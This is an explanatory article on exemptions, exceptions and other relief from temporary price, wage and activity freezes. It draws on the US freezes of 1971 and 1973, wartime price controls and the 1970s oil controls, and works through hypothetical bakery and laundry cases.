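# Exemptions from Temporary Freezes and Pauses, and How They Weaken Them

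## Temporary freezes and the kinds of relief from them

A freeze is a temporary order that holds an activity, a price or a wage at the level it had on a given date. Governments have used freezes mainly against inflation. On August 15, 1971, President Richard Nixon froze nearly all prices, rents and wages in the United States for 90 days. A moratorium, or pause, is a freeze that allows no new activity. For example, a town might issue no building permits for six months, or a laboratory might stop training an AI model until it has better safeguards.

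Eventually a freeze applies to someone for whom it makes little sense, and the people in charge have to decide whether to exempt that person. Each exemption makes the freeze easier to live with, but it also allows some of the frozen activity to resume.

### How a freeze sets its level, and why governments choose one

A freeze sets its ceiling from the prices, wages or output of a *base period*, the days or weeks before it begins. In *Executive Order 11615* (1971), Nixon chose the 30 days ending August 14. Sellers could charge no more than the highest price at which they had done a "substantial volume" of business in that period, and those with no sales then had to use the nearest earlier 30 days in which they had some. Officials read "substantial" as at least a tenth of the total, according to the administration's account in the Economic Report of the President, *Inflation Control Under the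 Economic Stabilization Act*. They also dated a sale from the day the goods shipped, so the freeze still applied to a July order for September delivery at a higher price.

Suppose a bakery comes under a 90-day freeze on the same terms, which starts without warning on October 1 and uses September as the base period. In September the bakery sold 1,000 large loaves, 850 at $4.00 and 150 at $4.50. Fifteen percent sold at the higher price, so the ceiling is $4.50. If only 50 had sold at $4.50, the ceiling would be $4.00.

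Nixon's administration considered using guidelines backed only by persuasion instead of a freeze. It rejected them partly because it expected the public to see them as a first step toward compulsory controls. Firms and unions would then raise prices and wages while they still could, as the early months of the Korean War had suggested. The administration thought detailed compulsory controls had much the same flaw, because officials need time to write and publish the rules, and everyone can see them coming. A freeze needs little more than a start date, so officials could impose one with almost no planning before August 15, when they feared a leak, and use the 90 days to prepare something more durable. The administration was defending its own policy, but its argument about anticipation doesn't depend on its good faith, because a seller who expects a ceiling based on next month's prices has a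 reason to raise them before that month ends.

The same officials did not think a freeze could last. New products, new technology and changing tastes keep moving prices, and those movements steer labor and materials to where people want them. The Economic Report of the President calls an indefinite freeze "unworkable in a dynamic economy".

A freeze that comes without warning can trap a seller at an unusually low price. Suppose the bakery sold its rolls at half price all through September, to win back customers after some roadworks. A surprise freeze would hold the rolls at that price until the end of December. With a week's notice the owner would have ended the sale, but every other seller in the country would have done the same, and most would also have raised their ordinary prices, making the freeze less effective.

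### Kinds of relief

An *exclusion* is something that a freeze's text or a size threshold leaves out from the start. Nixon's order did not apply to raw farm products, so farmers could raise prices on them without permission.

An *exemption* releases a whole class of people or activities from the freeze. An *exception*, also called a waiver, releases a single applicant after someone has reviewed that applicant's case.

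*Grandfathering* lets projects or contracts that began before the freeze continue. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress similarly put certain pollution limits on new and significantly modified industrial plants but not on existing ones.

In *relief by interpretation*, officials rule that the text of the freeze never forbade the act, so no release is needed. In 1971 they let employers raise a worker's pay for a genuine promotion to a job of greater responsibility. They reasoned that the freeze held the wage for a given job, and this worker now had a different job.

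In *Unrules*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters (2021) sort all such relief into two groups. "Carveouts" are categorical and are written into the rule, either from the start or by a later amendment. They include exclusions, exemptions and grandfather clauses. "Dispensations" are granted afterwards, case by case, and leave the rule unchanged for everyone else. For a short freeze, carveouts take less work in practice because anyone who fits one can rely on it without asking, whereas a dispensation requires an application and an official with the time to read it.

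The groups are not perfectly distinct. Coglianese and colleagues cite the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's example of a state law that exempted "all" cities with more than 165,000 and fewer than 166,000 inhabitants. The law was written as a rule about a class of cities, but its effect looks very much like a favor to one city.

The American oil controls of the 1970s defined the kinds of relief unusually clearly, and the definitions are still in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US agencies' rules. An exemption is a release from the obligation to comply with some part of the rules. An exception is a waiver or modification of a requirement "under a specific set of facts". An interpretation is a written statement by the agency's lawyers of how the existing rules apply to a particular act. An adjustment changes the base-period figure and leaves the rest of the rule alone.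 The drafters evidently expected applicants to confuse these, because the Code has a clause on requests for an interpretation that are also, or could be mistaken for, applications for an exception or exemption.

Most other sources use the words loosely. Nixon gave the new Cost of Living Council, the cabinet-level body in charge of the 1971 freeze, the power to "make exceptions or grant exemptions" but defined neither term. The administration's account of that freeze counts requests for both together, then calls the grants "individual exemptions". Current American nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations use "exemption" for relief that depends on the particular circumstances of a case. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, calls relief a "waiver" if Congress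 expressly authorized the agency to give it and an "exemption" if the authority is only implied. Coglianese and colleagues conclude that the label on a dispensation matters less than its function. That seems right, so a reader can learn little from a count of "exemptions" without knowing whether each one freed an industry or a single firm.

### The bakery's problems

In June the bakery agreed to pay its staff a dollar an hour more from November 1. Grandfathering is the relief that fits, because the agreement is older than the freeze. In 1971 the Cost of Living Council had to decide whether to allow raises that employers had agreed to before the freeze. The case for allowing them was respectable, since a government should respect contracts and a signed contract is easy to tell apart from a mere hope of higher pay. The opposing case was that workers without contracts had expected raises too,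 and that neither logic nor fairness justified putting them second. The council refused the raises and held everyone to the rates that employers had actually paid in the base period, partly because it thought public support depended on equal treatment.

The council had a second reason, which the bakery illustrates. If the staff get their dollar while the loaf stays at $4.50, the owner pays for it out of profit and will soon ask for a higher price. The council feared that some firms in that position might cut production, and it saw no way to identify which ones deserved relief within 90 days. There was an exception to equal treatment. A separate committee was already reviewing construction wages when the freeze began, and union contracts settled before August 15 and waiting in its backlog could still take effect if the committee approved them.

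Eggs pose a different problem. The bakery's freeze excludes farm produce, and the egg farmer raises prices by a third. This exclusion helps the farmer but hurts the bakery, which must still sell its cakes at September prices. An exemption could let every food processor add the extra cost of raw produce to its prices, or an exception could go to a bakery that suffers far more than the others, perhaps one that makes little but custard tarts. In 1971 the council did not let processors pass on higher farm prices in this way. It did broaden the definition of "raw" slightly, which gave relief by interpretation to the products newly included.

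The rules for imported ingredients were more elaborate. Nixon had put a surcharge on many imports, generally 10 percent, and because the government had caused that cost, the council let sellers pass it on dollar for dollar to the final buyer. Sellers could pass on increases caused by world markets or a weaker dollar only while the product kept its original form. A grocer could therefore raise the price of a bottle of imported vanilla to cover both kinds of increase, but a bakery that used the vanilla in a cake could pass on only the surcharge.

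The bakery also sells a fruit cake all year, at $12 in September and $18 every December. Many sellers have a product like this, so it makes sense to exempt the whole class. The council wrote such an exemption in 1971 for prices with a "large distinct fluctuation at a specific, identifiable point" in each of the past three years, and let them rise to their level in the same season a year earlier. Under that rule the cake can go back to $18. A Christmas bread that the bakery sells only in December needs no relief, because it had no September sales and its base period is already last December. A bakery that opened two years ago falls just outside the exemption because it can't show three years of seasonal prices, so it has to apply for an exception.

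In November the bakery starts selling soup, for which it has no earlier price. What counts as a new product and what its ceiling should be are both matters of interpretation. The council treated a product as new if it was "substantially different" and not merely changed in fashion, style, form or packaging. The seller could then charge the price of comparable products, or add the normal markup on similar products to the unit cost. If a bowl of soup costs $3.00 to make and the usual markup is 50 percent, the bakery may charge $4.50. A familiar loaf in a new wrapper keeps its old ceiling, because otherwise bakers could avoid the freeze by changing the packaging.

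None of this helps with the half-price rolls. The roadworks and the September sale were peculiar to this one bakery, so nobody would write a general rule to cover them. The bakery needs an exception, which could be what the oil controllers called an adjustment, where an official uses August instead of September as the base period for rolls and leaves the rest of the freeze unchanged.

### General rules and individual cases

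The rolls show an old problem with rules. A general rule depends on a few facts, such as the price in September, and leaves out others, such as why the price was low. That makes it quick to apply, but it also means the rule will sometimes give the wrong result. Nobody designed the freeze to make a baker sell at half price for three months. The nuclear rules provide for this kind of case directly. One of their grounds for relief is that applying a regulation in the particular circumstances "would not serve the underlying purpose of the rule".

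Applicants for relief from a freeze usually claim hardship, inequity or essential need. Hardship is the claim that the freeze would do the applicant severe harm that others do not suffer. For transport rules under the Defense Production Act, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adjustments or exceptions* uses the phrase "not suffered generally by others in similar situations and circumstances". Inequity is the claim that the freeze leaves the applicant behind others it used to keep pace with. The Code's *Standard of review* for energy petitions lists "gross inequity" alongside "serious hardship". Essential need is the claim that the public, rather than the applicant, would suffer if the activity stopped, which is why state orders closing businesses during the COVID-19 epidemic let providers of "essential services" stay open.

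Each correction weakens the rule. ACUS warns that when an agency excuses some parties and not others, its decision may be biased or appear so. The rule's effect also becomes harder to predict, because it depends on whether an official accepts a baker's story about roadworks. Once an official has accepted that story, other bakers will say that their own Septembers were unusual too. Writing the correction down as a general exemption avoids the favoritism but leaves new people just outside it, like the two-year-old bakery with its fruit cake.

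ACUS sensibly advises agencies that grant many similar waivers to consider revising the regulation, but a 90-day freeze leaves little time for that. Nixon's officials instead assumed that people could endure the hardships and inequities for 90 days, an assumption that becomes less plausible with every extension. The oil controls lasted for years, and the government set up a standing office to grant exceptions to firms that suffered disproportionately. ACUS calls this process a "safety valve" and says the office quickly became "an important locus of power" within the Department of Energy.

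## Refusing almost every exception: the US freezes of 1971 and 1973

During the 1971 freeze, the Cost of Living Council granted about one in a thousand requests for relief. According to the Economic Report of the President, it considered nearly 6,000 requests and approved five. An essay in VQR, an American literary quarterly, puts the number of approvals at six and describes them all as very minor.

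The 1971 freeze ran its full 90 days, and surveys showed strong public support for it. In June 1973 Nixon tried again with a freeze on prices alone. Officials judged requests for exemptions by much the same strict standard, but this time the government lifted the freeze on most food after five weeks.

### Running the 1971 freeze

The council, a committee of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials chaired by the Secretary of the Treasury, decided policy. It left the daily work to the Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP), an agency of about 300 people that normally coordinated the federal response to natural disasters. Michael Martorelli writes in *Financial History* (2021) that Nixon chose such a small agency on purpose. As a lawyer in the wartime Office of Price Administration in 1942, Nixon had seen how entangled a semi-permanent price agency could become. The OEP also had a formal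 claim to the job because planning for economic controls was one of its emergency duties, although only one employee had been doing that planning, according to Rigby (1979) in *The Administration of Economic Controls*.

The OEP relied heavily on other agencies' offices and staff. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, had 360 offices, mostly in cities, and the Agricultural Stabilization and Conservation Service had another 2,019 in rural areas. The OEP expanded its own staff to 560 and borrowed another 485 people from other agencies. Together, the agencies handled about a million inquiries in 90 days, 39 percent of them about prices, 31 percent about rents and 30 percent about wages. Most callers only wanted to know what the rules meant. The VQR essay describes "an almost naïve charm" in the letters from businesses, which asked how to comply with the freeze rather than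 how to get out of it.

Kagan's *Regulatory Justice* is a case study of the council and the OEP. Payton (1979) reviewed the book in *The Little Agency That Could*, published in the *Michigan Law Review*. Rigby's law review note is useful for the reasoning behind individual refusals because it draws on the control program's working papers and on a book by Arnold Weber, the council's executive director.

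### What people asked for, and why officials refused

About 2,500 of the country's 11.6 million businesses asked for permission to raise prices. Some 2,000 of its 78 million workers asked for higher wages, and fewer than 1,000 requests concerned rent. The article in Financial History treats these small numbers as a sign that the public accepted the freeze, which is probably part of the explanation. But few people will apply if they expect a refusal, and people had plenty of opportunity to learn what to expect from a million inquiries. The number of requests is therefore weak evidence of how many people the freeze hurt.

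Many of the requests came from people whose financial troubles had nothing to do with the freeze. Many others came from people who wanted to do something the rules already allowed. The Economic Report doesn't give the size of either group. The council must have turned away well under 6,000 people with a real grievance, though it is hard to say how far under.

Officials recognized hardship among the remaining applicants only if they could not survive until the freeze ended. Rigby explains that even applicants close to bankruptcy had to prove that they hadn't contributed to their own difficulties and had exhausted every alternative. The bakery with the half-price rolls would fail this test because it can survive three months of cheap rolls and its owner chose to hold the sale.

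Applicants who claimed inequity did even worse. During the freeze, officials accepted the claim only where local supply or a local market was distorted. A firm that had merely fallen behind its competitors had no ground for relief.

The Financial History article describes some of the increases that officials did approve. Construction workers, teachers, people earning less than the minimum wage and people with recent promotions could receive raises. Municipalities could raise water and sewer rates, and one life insurance company could charge more for a group health policy. Only the insurance company is clearly a single applicant. The rest are groups, and some of them, such as promoted workers, got relief through an interpretation of the rules. The number of exemptions depends heavily on how the word is defined, which may be why the totals of five and six don't match.

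### Relief without an application

People got far more relief from the text of the freeze and from the council's rulings on it than from individual exceptions. The table lists the main rulings and the kind of relief each gave.

| Who had the problem | What the council allowed | Kind of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with raises agreed before August 15 | No raise during the freeze | None |
| Landlords whose tenants had already signed leases at higher rents | No increase | None |
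| Sellers of raw farm products and seafood | Any price | Exclusion |
| Processors who bought those products | No higher prices, though a few more products counted as "raw" | Interpretation, for a few |
| Exporters | Any price on goods sold abroad | Exclusion |
| Sellers of imported goods | The import surcharge, plus other import price increases if the goods kept their original form | Exemption |
| Sellers with a regular seasonal peak | The previous year's price for that season | Exemption |
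| Sellers of genuinely new products | A comparable product's price, or cost plus the usual markup | Interpretation |
| Promoted workers, and apprentices who moved up a level | The pay for the new job or level | Interpretation |
| Workers paid less than the minimum wage, or less because of illegal discrimination | The raise that the law required | Exemption |

The first two refusals in the table follow from the rule that actual payments in the base period set the ceiling. The deposits tenants had put down on some of those leases made no difference.

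The exclusions were much larger than anything an applicant could have won. Rigby lists several reasons for excluding raw farm products. Earlier American controls had excluded them too. Officials feared shortages and black markets, and they thought that even pretending to control these prices would overwhelm the staff. Federal programs also supported the prices of many crops, so if the freeze had held a price down, the law might have required the government to buy the crop. An applicant might have made similar arguments about public need and practicality, but the administration accepted these once for the entire farm sector, without requiring any farmer to apply.

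Interest rates, dividends, profits and taxes were also outside the freeze. The administration argued that the law gave it no explicit power over interest rates. It sent telegrams to about 1,300 large companies asking them not to raise their dividends, and nearly all agreed. Public demand for a freeze on property and other taxes was heavy, but officials never seriously considered one.

Consumer prices still rose at an annual rate of 2.0 percent during the 1971 freeze, according to *Controls and Inflation* (Kosters and Ahalt, 1977). A good part of that rise probably came from prices the freeze didn't cover and increases its rules allowed, since five exceptions can't account for it.

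Relief by interpretation suited the council because an official could give the answer over the phone, the same answer applied to everyone with the same facts, and nobody appeared to be getting a favor. But officials could only interpret what the text said. They could reasonably read "the wage for a given job" as excluding a promotion, but no reading of "the highest price in the base period" would help a baker whose price in that period was unusually low.

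Officials also interpreted the freeze to cover some odd markets. After the American Philatelic Society appealed on behalf of stamp collectors, the council ruled that collectors' stamps were covered. A work of art could sell for no more than the highest price paid for "comparable work" in the base period. Rigby thinks, with good reason, that pursuing complete coverage wasted scarce staff on markets that had little bearing on inflation.

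### The case for refusal

The council's case for refusing nearly everyone had three premises. People could endure the hardships and inequities because the freeze would last only 90 days. The public would support a freeze that treated everyone equally, and special treatment would erode that support. And officials couldn't work out within 90 days which applicants deserved relief. If all three were true, an exception would do little good and some harm, and officials would often grant it to the wrong people.

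A freeze hurts a seller more the longer it lasts and the faster the seller's costs are rising. In the eight months before August 1971, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, or about 0.9 percent in 90 days. If a seller's costs rose at that pace while its prices stayed fixed, its profit would be down by a little less than a cent per dollar of sales on the last day. Most businesses can bear that, and many lost less because the freeze also froze the wages they paid and the prices their suppliers charged.

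Workers could lose much more. Kosters and Ahalt report that new union contracts in manufacturing gave an average first-year raise of 10.9 percent in 1971. A worker who earned $150 a week and was due a raise of that size on August 16 would have lost about $210 by mid-November. The refusal to allow such raises was the council's most disputed, and Congress evidently thought some of the losses were unreasonable. Congress's 1971 amendments to the controls law reversed the administration's policy by requiring employers to pay some of the missing raises retroactively.

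If sellers know that prices will be free again in a few weeks, those who can wait have a reason to stop selling, which is a disadvantage of short freezes that the council's premise leaves out. The council feared that higher wages would lead some firms to cut production, partly because those firms could expect relief once the freeze ended.

The government needed consent because it had only a few thousand people, many of them part-time, to watch millions of prices. Weber admitted that effective control was practically impossible for some goods. He wrote that the general strategy was to create enough restraint, or at least enough uncertainty, to make sellers lean toward keeping prices where they were.

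The freeze had a good deal of public support. The IRS made more than 85,000 spot checks and found over 90 percent compliance, and more than half of the violators promptly corrected the problem when inspectors pointed it out. The public sent in nearly 50,000 complaints of violations, most of which proved unfounded. Only about 200 cases of persistent refusal went to the OEP's regional offices. These figures come from the administration, which had an interest in a good result. But the VQR essay, which is scathing about almost everything the controllers did later, also calls public support for the freeze "incredible".

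It is less clear whether equal treatment produced this support, because the freeze did not treat everyone equally. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, formally opposed it on August 19, four days after it began. Union leaders said that it demanded uneven sacrifices of working people, and many others were disappointed that it didn't cover interest rates, dividends or profits. Rigby notes that the freeze also left out raw farm products, which were highly visible, without provoking severe public complaint. It therefore seems unlikely that the public's sense of fairness depended on freezing the prices of minor items such as collectors' stamps.

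The premise could still hold if people tolerate broad exclusions with a stated reason but resent favors to particular firms. That is plausible, but the 1971 freeze can't confirm it, because the council granted so few favors that the public had little to resent.

Concern for public consent can also favor granting an exemption. After the freeze, a new Pay Board took over wage controls and was asked whether the baseball pitcher Vida Blue could accept a raise from $14,000 to $92,000. The board concluded that athletes' salaries mattered little to the economy, and it feared that trying and failing to control such conspicuous salaries would damage compliance elsewhere. The council exempted professional athletes at the board's request. Entertainers got no similar exemption, largely because they had no case as famous as Blue's.

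The courts also limited the council's power to refuse exceptions. On September 10 the Amalgamated Meat Cutters, a union whose members had lost agreed raises, sued to have the freeze declared unconstitutional. A three-judge court upheld it in late October, partly because the controls had to meet a standard of fairness and equity and judges could review them. Rigby notes that some lawyers thought the freeze would not have been upheld without an effective exceptions procedure. The council could refuse nearly every request, but on this view it could not have announced in advance that it would refuse them all.

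The claim that officials had no time to judge individual cases is partly right. They considered all of the nearly 6,000 requests they received in 90 days. That is about 67 a day, which was manageable for an organization of about a thousand people with thousands more to call on. It was harder to find out whether an applicant's story was true. Someone had to examine the accounts, decide whether the freeze or bad management had caused the trouble, and consider how a higher price would affect the applicant's customers. Later in the control program, an average exception took four to five weeks. At that speed, a bakery that applied in the third week of a 90-day freeze would have its answer with about five weeks left, which is late but still useful.

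By late 1973 the agencies had received 51,850 requests for exceptions of all kinds. They had granted 2,247 and denied 12,865, so about 15 percent of the requests they decided succeeded. Most of the others were duplicates, had become moot when the rules changed, or needed no exception. If the council had granted requests at that rate in 1971, it would have approved at most about 900, a tiny number compared with 11.6 million businesses. But those approvals would have encouraged more people to apply, and nobody knows how many. The council could probably have helped more of its existing applicants, but it had better reason to doubt that it could handle the new ones this would attract.

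### The freeze of June 1973

When the first freeze expired in November 1971, the government replaced it with a more flexible system called Phase II. Firms could raise prices if their costs had risen, subject to a limit on profit margins, and the general standard for pay raises was 5.5 percent. Phase III, which began in January 1973, left most firms to apply these standards themselves. By then food prices had started to climb. Between January and June, food prices in the consumer price index rose at an annual rate of 20.8 percent, and prices for meat, poultry and fish rose at 39.6 percent. The government put ceilings on meat prices at the end of March, but they did little to calm people.

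Kosters and Ahalt argue that the looser rules of Phase III had little to do with the acceleration in prices. It began with food, which had stayed under mandatory controls. But the public and Congress blamed the loose rules and demanded strong action. On June 13 Nixon announced a new freeze of up to 60 days, despite economic judgments that the disruption would outweigh any benefit to price stability.

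The 1973 freeze covered prices but not wages, like New Zealand's freeze of 1970. As in 1971, raw farm products were exempt. When deciding on exceptions, officials again considered whether the applicant could survive the freeze and gave almost no weight to inequity.

The 1973 freeze was a month shorter than the 1971 freeze, but it could do a food processor much more harm because ingredient costs were rising faster. Suppose a processor sells a product at a frozen price of $1.00, spends 75 cents on raw farm products and 22 cents on everything else, and keeps 3 cents. In the months before the 1971 freeze, retail food prices rose at an annual rate of 4.7 percent. If ingredient costs rise at that rate for 90 days, they reach about 76 cents, and the processor still makes about 2 cents. In early 1973, farm prices rose at an annual rate of 45.8 percent, according to *An Appraisal of the Wage-Price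 Control Program* (Bosworth and Vroman, 1977). At that rate, the ingredients cost nearly 80 cents after only 60 days, and the processor loses almost 2 cents on every sale.

The survival test leads to the wrong decision in a case like this, because the applicant's hardship is a poor measure of the damage. A processor who loses money on every sale can usually survive a 60-day freeze by making less of the product, or none. Officials who ask only whether the firm will survive will therefore refuse the exception, and its customers won't have the food.

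Two other conditions made the squeeze worse. In 1971 the council had frozen wages partly to protect firms from rising costs while their prices were fixed, but in 1973 firms lacked that protection. Foreign demand for American farm products was also strong. When Nixon announced the freeze, he asked Congress for more flexible authority over exports, but the government decided against comprehensive controls on farm exports because they would have compromised other goals. World markets were pushing up raw food prices, so fixed retail prices could not last long.

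On July 18, 35 days into the freeze, the government released food and put it under new rules. Kosters and Ahalt say it started with food because that was the sector "where market disruptions were most severe". Beef prices, however, stayed frozen. The ceiling applied to the meat but not to live animals, so packers could face rising cattle prices without being able to charge more for beef. Cattle owners could also see that other foods had been released and that the beef ceiling was temporary, which gave them a good reason to delay selling. The freeze on most other goods lasted until August 12.

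The number of applications also suggests more strain in 1973. Over the whole program, the agencies completed action on about 8,100 requests for price exceptions, nearly two-thirds of which were submitted during the two freezes. If about 2,500 of those came in during the 1971 freeze, roughly 2,900 came in during the 60-day freeze of 1973, well over one and a half times as many per day as in 1971. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different sources, which may count requests differently.

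A more generous exceptions process would not have helped much, because many processors had nearly the same problem and officials would have had to write the same decision thousands of times. A single rule that lets every processor pass on the cost of ingredients works better. The new rules for food manufacturers let them add higher material costs to their prices dollar for dollar. The council's refusal of such a rule in 1971 had no serious consequences because farm prices were rising slowly. Refusing individual exceptions is much safer when the general rules already deal with the most common problem.

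### Getting ready for the next freeze

According to the VQR essay, business and labor remembered the discomfort of the 1971 freeze, and during Phase II they tried to get the highest prices they could, to have a good "base period" in case of another one. This gave firms that might have charged less than their legal maximum a reason to charge the maximum.

The bakery's owner would do the same. After three months of selling rolls at half price without an exception, the owner will be reluctant to hold another long sale while a second freeze is possible. The owner might also raise the price of bread as soon as the rules permit, even if business is slow and a lower price would attract more customers. The higher price is a form of insurance, which is more valuable if officials are known to refuse exceptions, because a high base price is then the only protection. Firms that had taken this precaution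 were proved right when a second freeze began in June 1973.

The VQR essay doesn't estimate how much this added to prices, and an estimate would be difficult to make because a firm that raises its price for this reason can usually cite rising costs too. But it means that the surprise that made the 1971 freeze work was partly a one-time advantage, because officials can't stop people from suspecting that another freeze might come, even if they keep its date secret.

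### What the controls did to prices

Kosters and Ahalt give the rate of consumer price inflation for each stage of the program:

| Period | Annual rate of increase in consumer prices |
|---|---|
| Eight months before controls | 3.6% |
| First freeze, August to November 1971 | 2.0% |
| Phase II, to January 1973 | 3.7% |
| Phase III, to June 1973 | 8.3% |
| Second freeze (June to July 1973 only) | 3.8% |
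| Phase IV, to April 1974 | 11.5% |
| Eight months after controls | 12.2% |

Inflation fell during both freezes and rose again after each. The effect of the first freeze was small in absolute terms. If prices had kept rising at 3.6 percent a year instead of 2.0 percent, they would have been about 0.4 percent higher by mid-November. The table can't show how much of any change the controls caused, because world food supplies fell, the dollar lost value, and an oil embargo began in late 1973, all while the controls were in force.

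Economists tried to separate these influences by fitting equations to wages and prices from the years before the controls, using the equations to predict what would have happened without controls, and comparing the predictions with what did happen. The method depends on the old relationships continuing to hold, and Bosworth and Vroman warn that wages were already rising faster than the equations predicted before August 1971.

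Gordon (1973), in *The Response of Wages and Prices to the First Two Years of Controls*, recalls his earlier finding that the first freeze and Phase II had slowed prices markedly and wages slightly by mid-1972. He then had to explain why prices had "exploded upward" over the following year. *The 1971-1974 Controls Program and the Price Level* covers the whole program, using a measure of how much of the economy was controlled at each point. It estimates that by February 1974 the controls had lowered prices other than food and energy by 3 to 4 percent. As the controls ended, prices rose rapidly to catch up, ending between zero and 2 percent below where they would have been without controls. Other economists have concluded that the catch-up was complete, or even that prices overshot.

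Wages followed a similar course after the first freeze. Bosworth and Vroman find that the freeze sharply reduced wage increases but that "they showed up again in the postfreeze period", partly as retroactive pay. For Phase II and after, they estimate that controls may have taken 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points off the annual growth of hourly earnings, and 1.5 to 3 points off new union settlements. Those estimates assume that the large raises of 1970 and early 1971 would otherwise have continued. If those raises were a temporary aberration, the controls had very little effect on wages. Bargaining in coal, steel and the railroads had begun before the freeze, and in early 1972 officials let the resulting large increases take effect without major changes.

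## Hardship: relief for those a freeze would ruin

Someone who asks for a hardship exemption claims that the harm is severe, that the freeze caused it, and that others in the same position have escaped it. An official who accepts all of this still has to decide how much relief is enough. In 1971 the Cost of Living Council could reject nearly every applicant because the harm was not severe enough, but in a longer freeze many more people can show severe harm, so the other tests start to matter.

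### Testing a claim

Suppose a laundry washes 100,000 pounds of hospital linen a month at a dollar a pound. Its costs are $96,000, so it makes $4,000. Then a freeze holds its price, and its costs rise by $10,000 a month. Natural gas accounts for $6,000 of the increase, and every laundry in the region pays the same. The other $4,000 goes to repayments on an oversized machine the owner chose to buy. The laundry now loses $6,000 a month, and it has $30,000 in the bank.

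If the freeze lasts three months, the laundry loses $18,000 but survives, so the council of 1971 would have refused it an exemption. If the freeze lasts a year, the laundry runs out of money after five months.

Causation is harder to judge, because the official has to imagine what would have happened without the freeze. The region's laundries would probably all have added about six cents a pound to cover the gas. At $1.06 a pound this laundry would break even, so the freeze is responsible for the whole monthly loss. But without the machine, the laundry would lose only $2,000 a month under the freeze, and its savings would last 15 months. An official who asks whether the freeze caused the loss will therefore find that it did, but one who asks whether the owner contributed to it will find that too, and refuse relief.

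If other laundries are losing the same six cents on gas, this one has no special claim, and the sensible remedy is a general rule that lets them all pass on the cost of gas. But suppose the gas company announced its increase in advance, and the other laundries had already raised their prices to $1.06 when the freeze began, while this one was due to review its prices two weeks later. Its competitors can then cover their gas and it can't, only because the freeze began before its price review.

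The official still has to choose a new price. An increase of 3.5 cents a pound would keep the laundry open for a year if it spent all its savings. An increase of six cents would match the competitors' price and let it break even. Restoring the old profit would take an increase of ten cents, and the hospitals would then be paying for the machine.

Applicants who pass one of the tests of causation and comparison tend to fail the other. When every seller's costs rise, sellers can usually charge more, so a freeze that stops them does cause the loss, but all sellers share it. If only one firm's costs rise, its loss is unusual, but competition would usually have kept its price down even without the freeze. Applicants pass both tests most easily when their price was unusually low at the time it was frozen, as with the laundry with the late price review or the bakery with the half-price rolls.

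### Price adjustments in the Second World War

The Office of Price Administration (OPA), which controlled American prices during the war, wrote a rule for roughly that kind of applicant. Its General Maximum Price Regulation of April 1942 capped most retail prices at their highest level of the previous month. A retailer could apply for a higher ceiling if the existing one was abnormally low compared with other retailers' ceilings and this caused substantial hardship. A shop with an ordinary ceiling and high costs did not qualify, nor did one that could easily manage with its low ceiling. Comparing shops' prices was also easier for officials than finding out why a shop was losing money.

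OPA did not think the law obliged it to make every seller profitable. The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942 required ceilings that were "generally fair and equitable". In *The Emergency Price Control Act of 1942*, Ginsburg, OPA's general counsel, said he thought a ceiling could clearly meet that standard and still be too low for a particular producer to sell at a profit. The original bill had required fairness "to buyers and sellers", but a House committee removed those words so that nobody would measure fairness by purely private interests.

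The Act directed OPA to account for rising costs, but only where the increase was general. In the laundry's case, that would include the gas but not the machine. OPA was to start from the prices of October 1 to 15, 1941, but if those were abnormal for a commodity, it could use the nearest representative two weeks. This corrected the starting point for every seller of the commodity, without requiring any of them to prove hardship.

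### The oil controls and their exceptions office

Congress passed the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act in 1973, after an embargo by Arab oil producers. In *Institutionalizing the Energy Crisis*, Aman (1980) calls it hastily passed crisis legislation that gave the president only "temporary authority" over oil prices and supplies. The controls nevertheless lasted until 1981.

A government board had already been giving oil importers relief from license fees for "exceptional hardship". According to *Apex Oil Co. v. Federal Energy Administration*, the Office of Exceptions and Appeals took over the board's duties in 1975. That office eventually became the Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) in the Department of Energy.

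Many of its cases concerned "old" oil, which came from properties already producing in 1972, up to the amount they had produced that year. Price controls made this oil cheap, so refiners with plenty of it had a large advantage. *Texaco, Inc., et al., v. Department of Energy, et al* (Bazelon, 1980), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the government shared out the advantage through *entitlements*. A refiner needed one entitlement for each barrel of old oil it refined. The department allotted them every month, and refiners that had used more old oil than their allotment covered had to buy entitlements from those that had used less.

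Suppose ten refiners each process 1,000 barrels a month, and 40 percent of all the oil is old. Each refiner gets 400 entitlements. One of them uses 700 barrels of old oil, so it must buy another 300 entitlements at $5 each, for $1,500. It then wins an exception that grants it 300 extra entitlements. The department subtracts those 300 from the total before dividing up the rest, so each refiner's ordinary allotment falls to 370. The refiner with the exception still has to buy 30, but it is $1,350 better off. The other nine lose $150 each, which covers that gain in full, so the relief costs the government nothing.

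The department could grant an exception only if it found that one was necessary to prevent "special hardship, inequity, or unfair distribution of burdens". The U.S. Code's *Requests for adjustments* also required the relief to be consistent with the law's other purposes and each decision to specify the standard it applied. These requirements were less strict than they sound. ACUS's 1983 statement on the program calls the three standards "extremely ambiguous" and says that OHA's published guidelines were sometimes little help in interpreting them. Congress used similar words for natural gas in 1978. *The FERC Adjustments Process Under Section 502(c)* (Noland and Penniman, 1980) counts more than 100 applications for relief from the new gas rules in the first year.

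An oil company that wanted an exception submitted its evidence, and firms that the exception might hurt received notice. OHA issued a proposed decision, considered objections, and had to hold a hearing if important facts were still in dispute. If the applicant would probably win and the balance of fairness favored it, OHA could grant interim relief.

Relief could come quickly. Commonwealth Oil applied on June 22, 1978, received a favorable proposed decision on June 30, and got interim relief on July 20, before the final decision on September 12. The interim order let the company keep the benefits it had already received even if the final decision went against it. The department was also using this exception to encourage refiners to take heavy crude from California, which had little to do with hardship.

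Commonwealth's competitors wanted to appeal to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an independent agency. Bazelon held that a firm could appeal there if the department had refused it an exception, but that competitors challenging a grant had to go to court instead. One reason was that Congress seemed more worried about wrongly refusing relief than about wrongly granting it. That makes sense if each grant spreads a small cost over many firms while a refusal may close one, but it makes less sense when there are hundreds of grants.

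ACUS adds that interim relief is hard to take back because other firms make plans that depend on it. It suggests that agencies consider using expiry dates or escrow accounts. Otherwise, an applicant with a weak case may gain a good deal just from having the case heard.

### What Schuck and Aman found

ACUS praises OHA for deciding cases quickly and professionally, even though the office had to apply vague standards to a very complicated industry. ACUS had commissioned a study of the office from Yale law professor Peter Schuck, who published it as *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (1984). Cato Institute's *Dispensing Justice at DOE* summarizes his four case studies.

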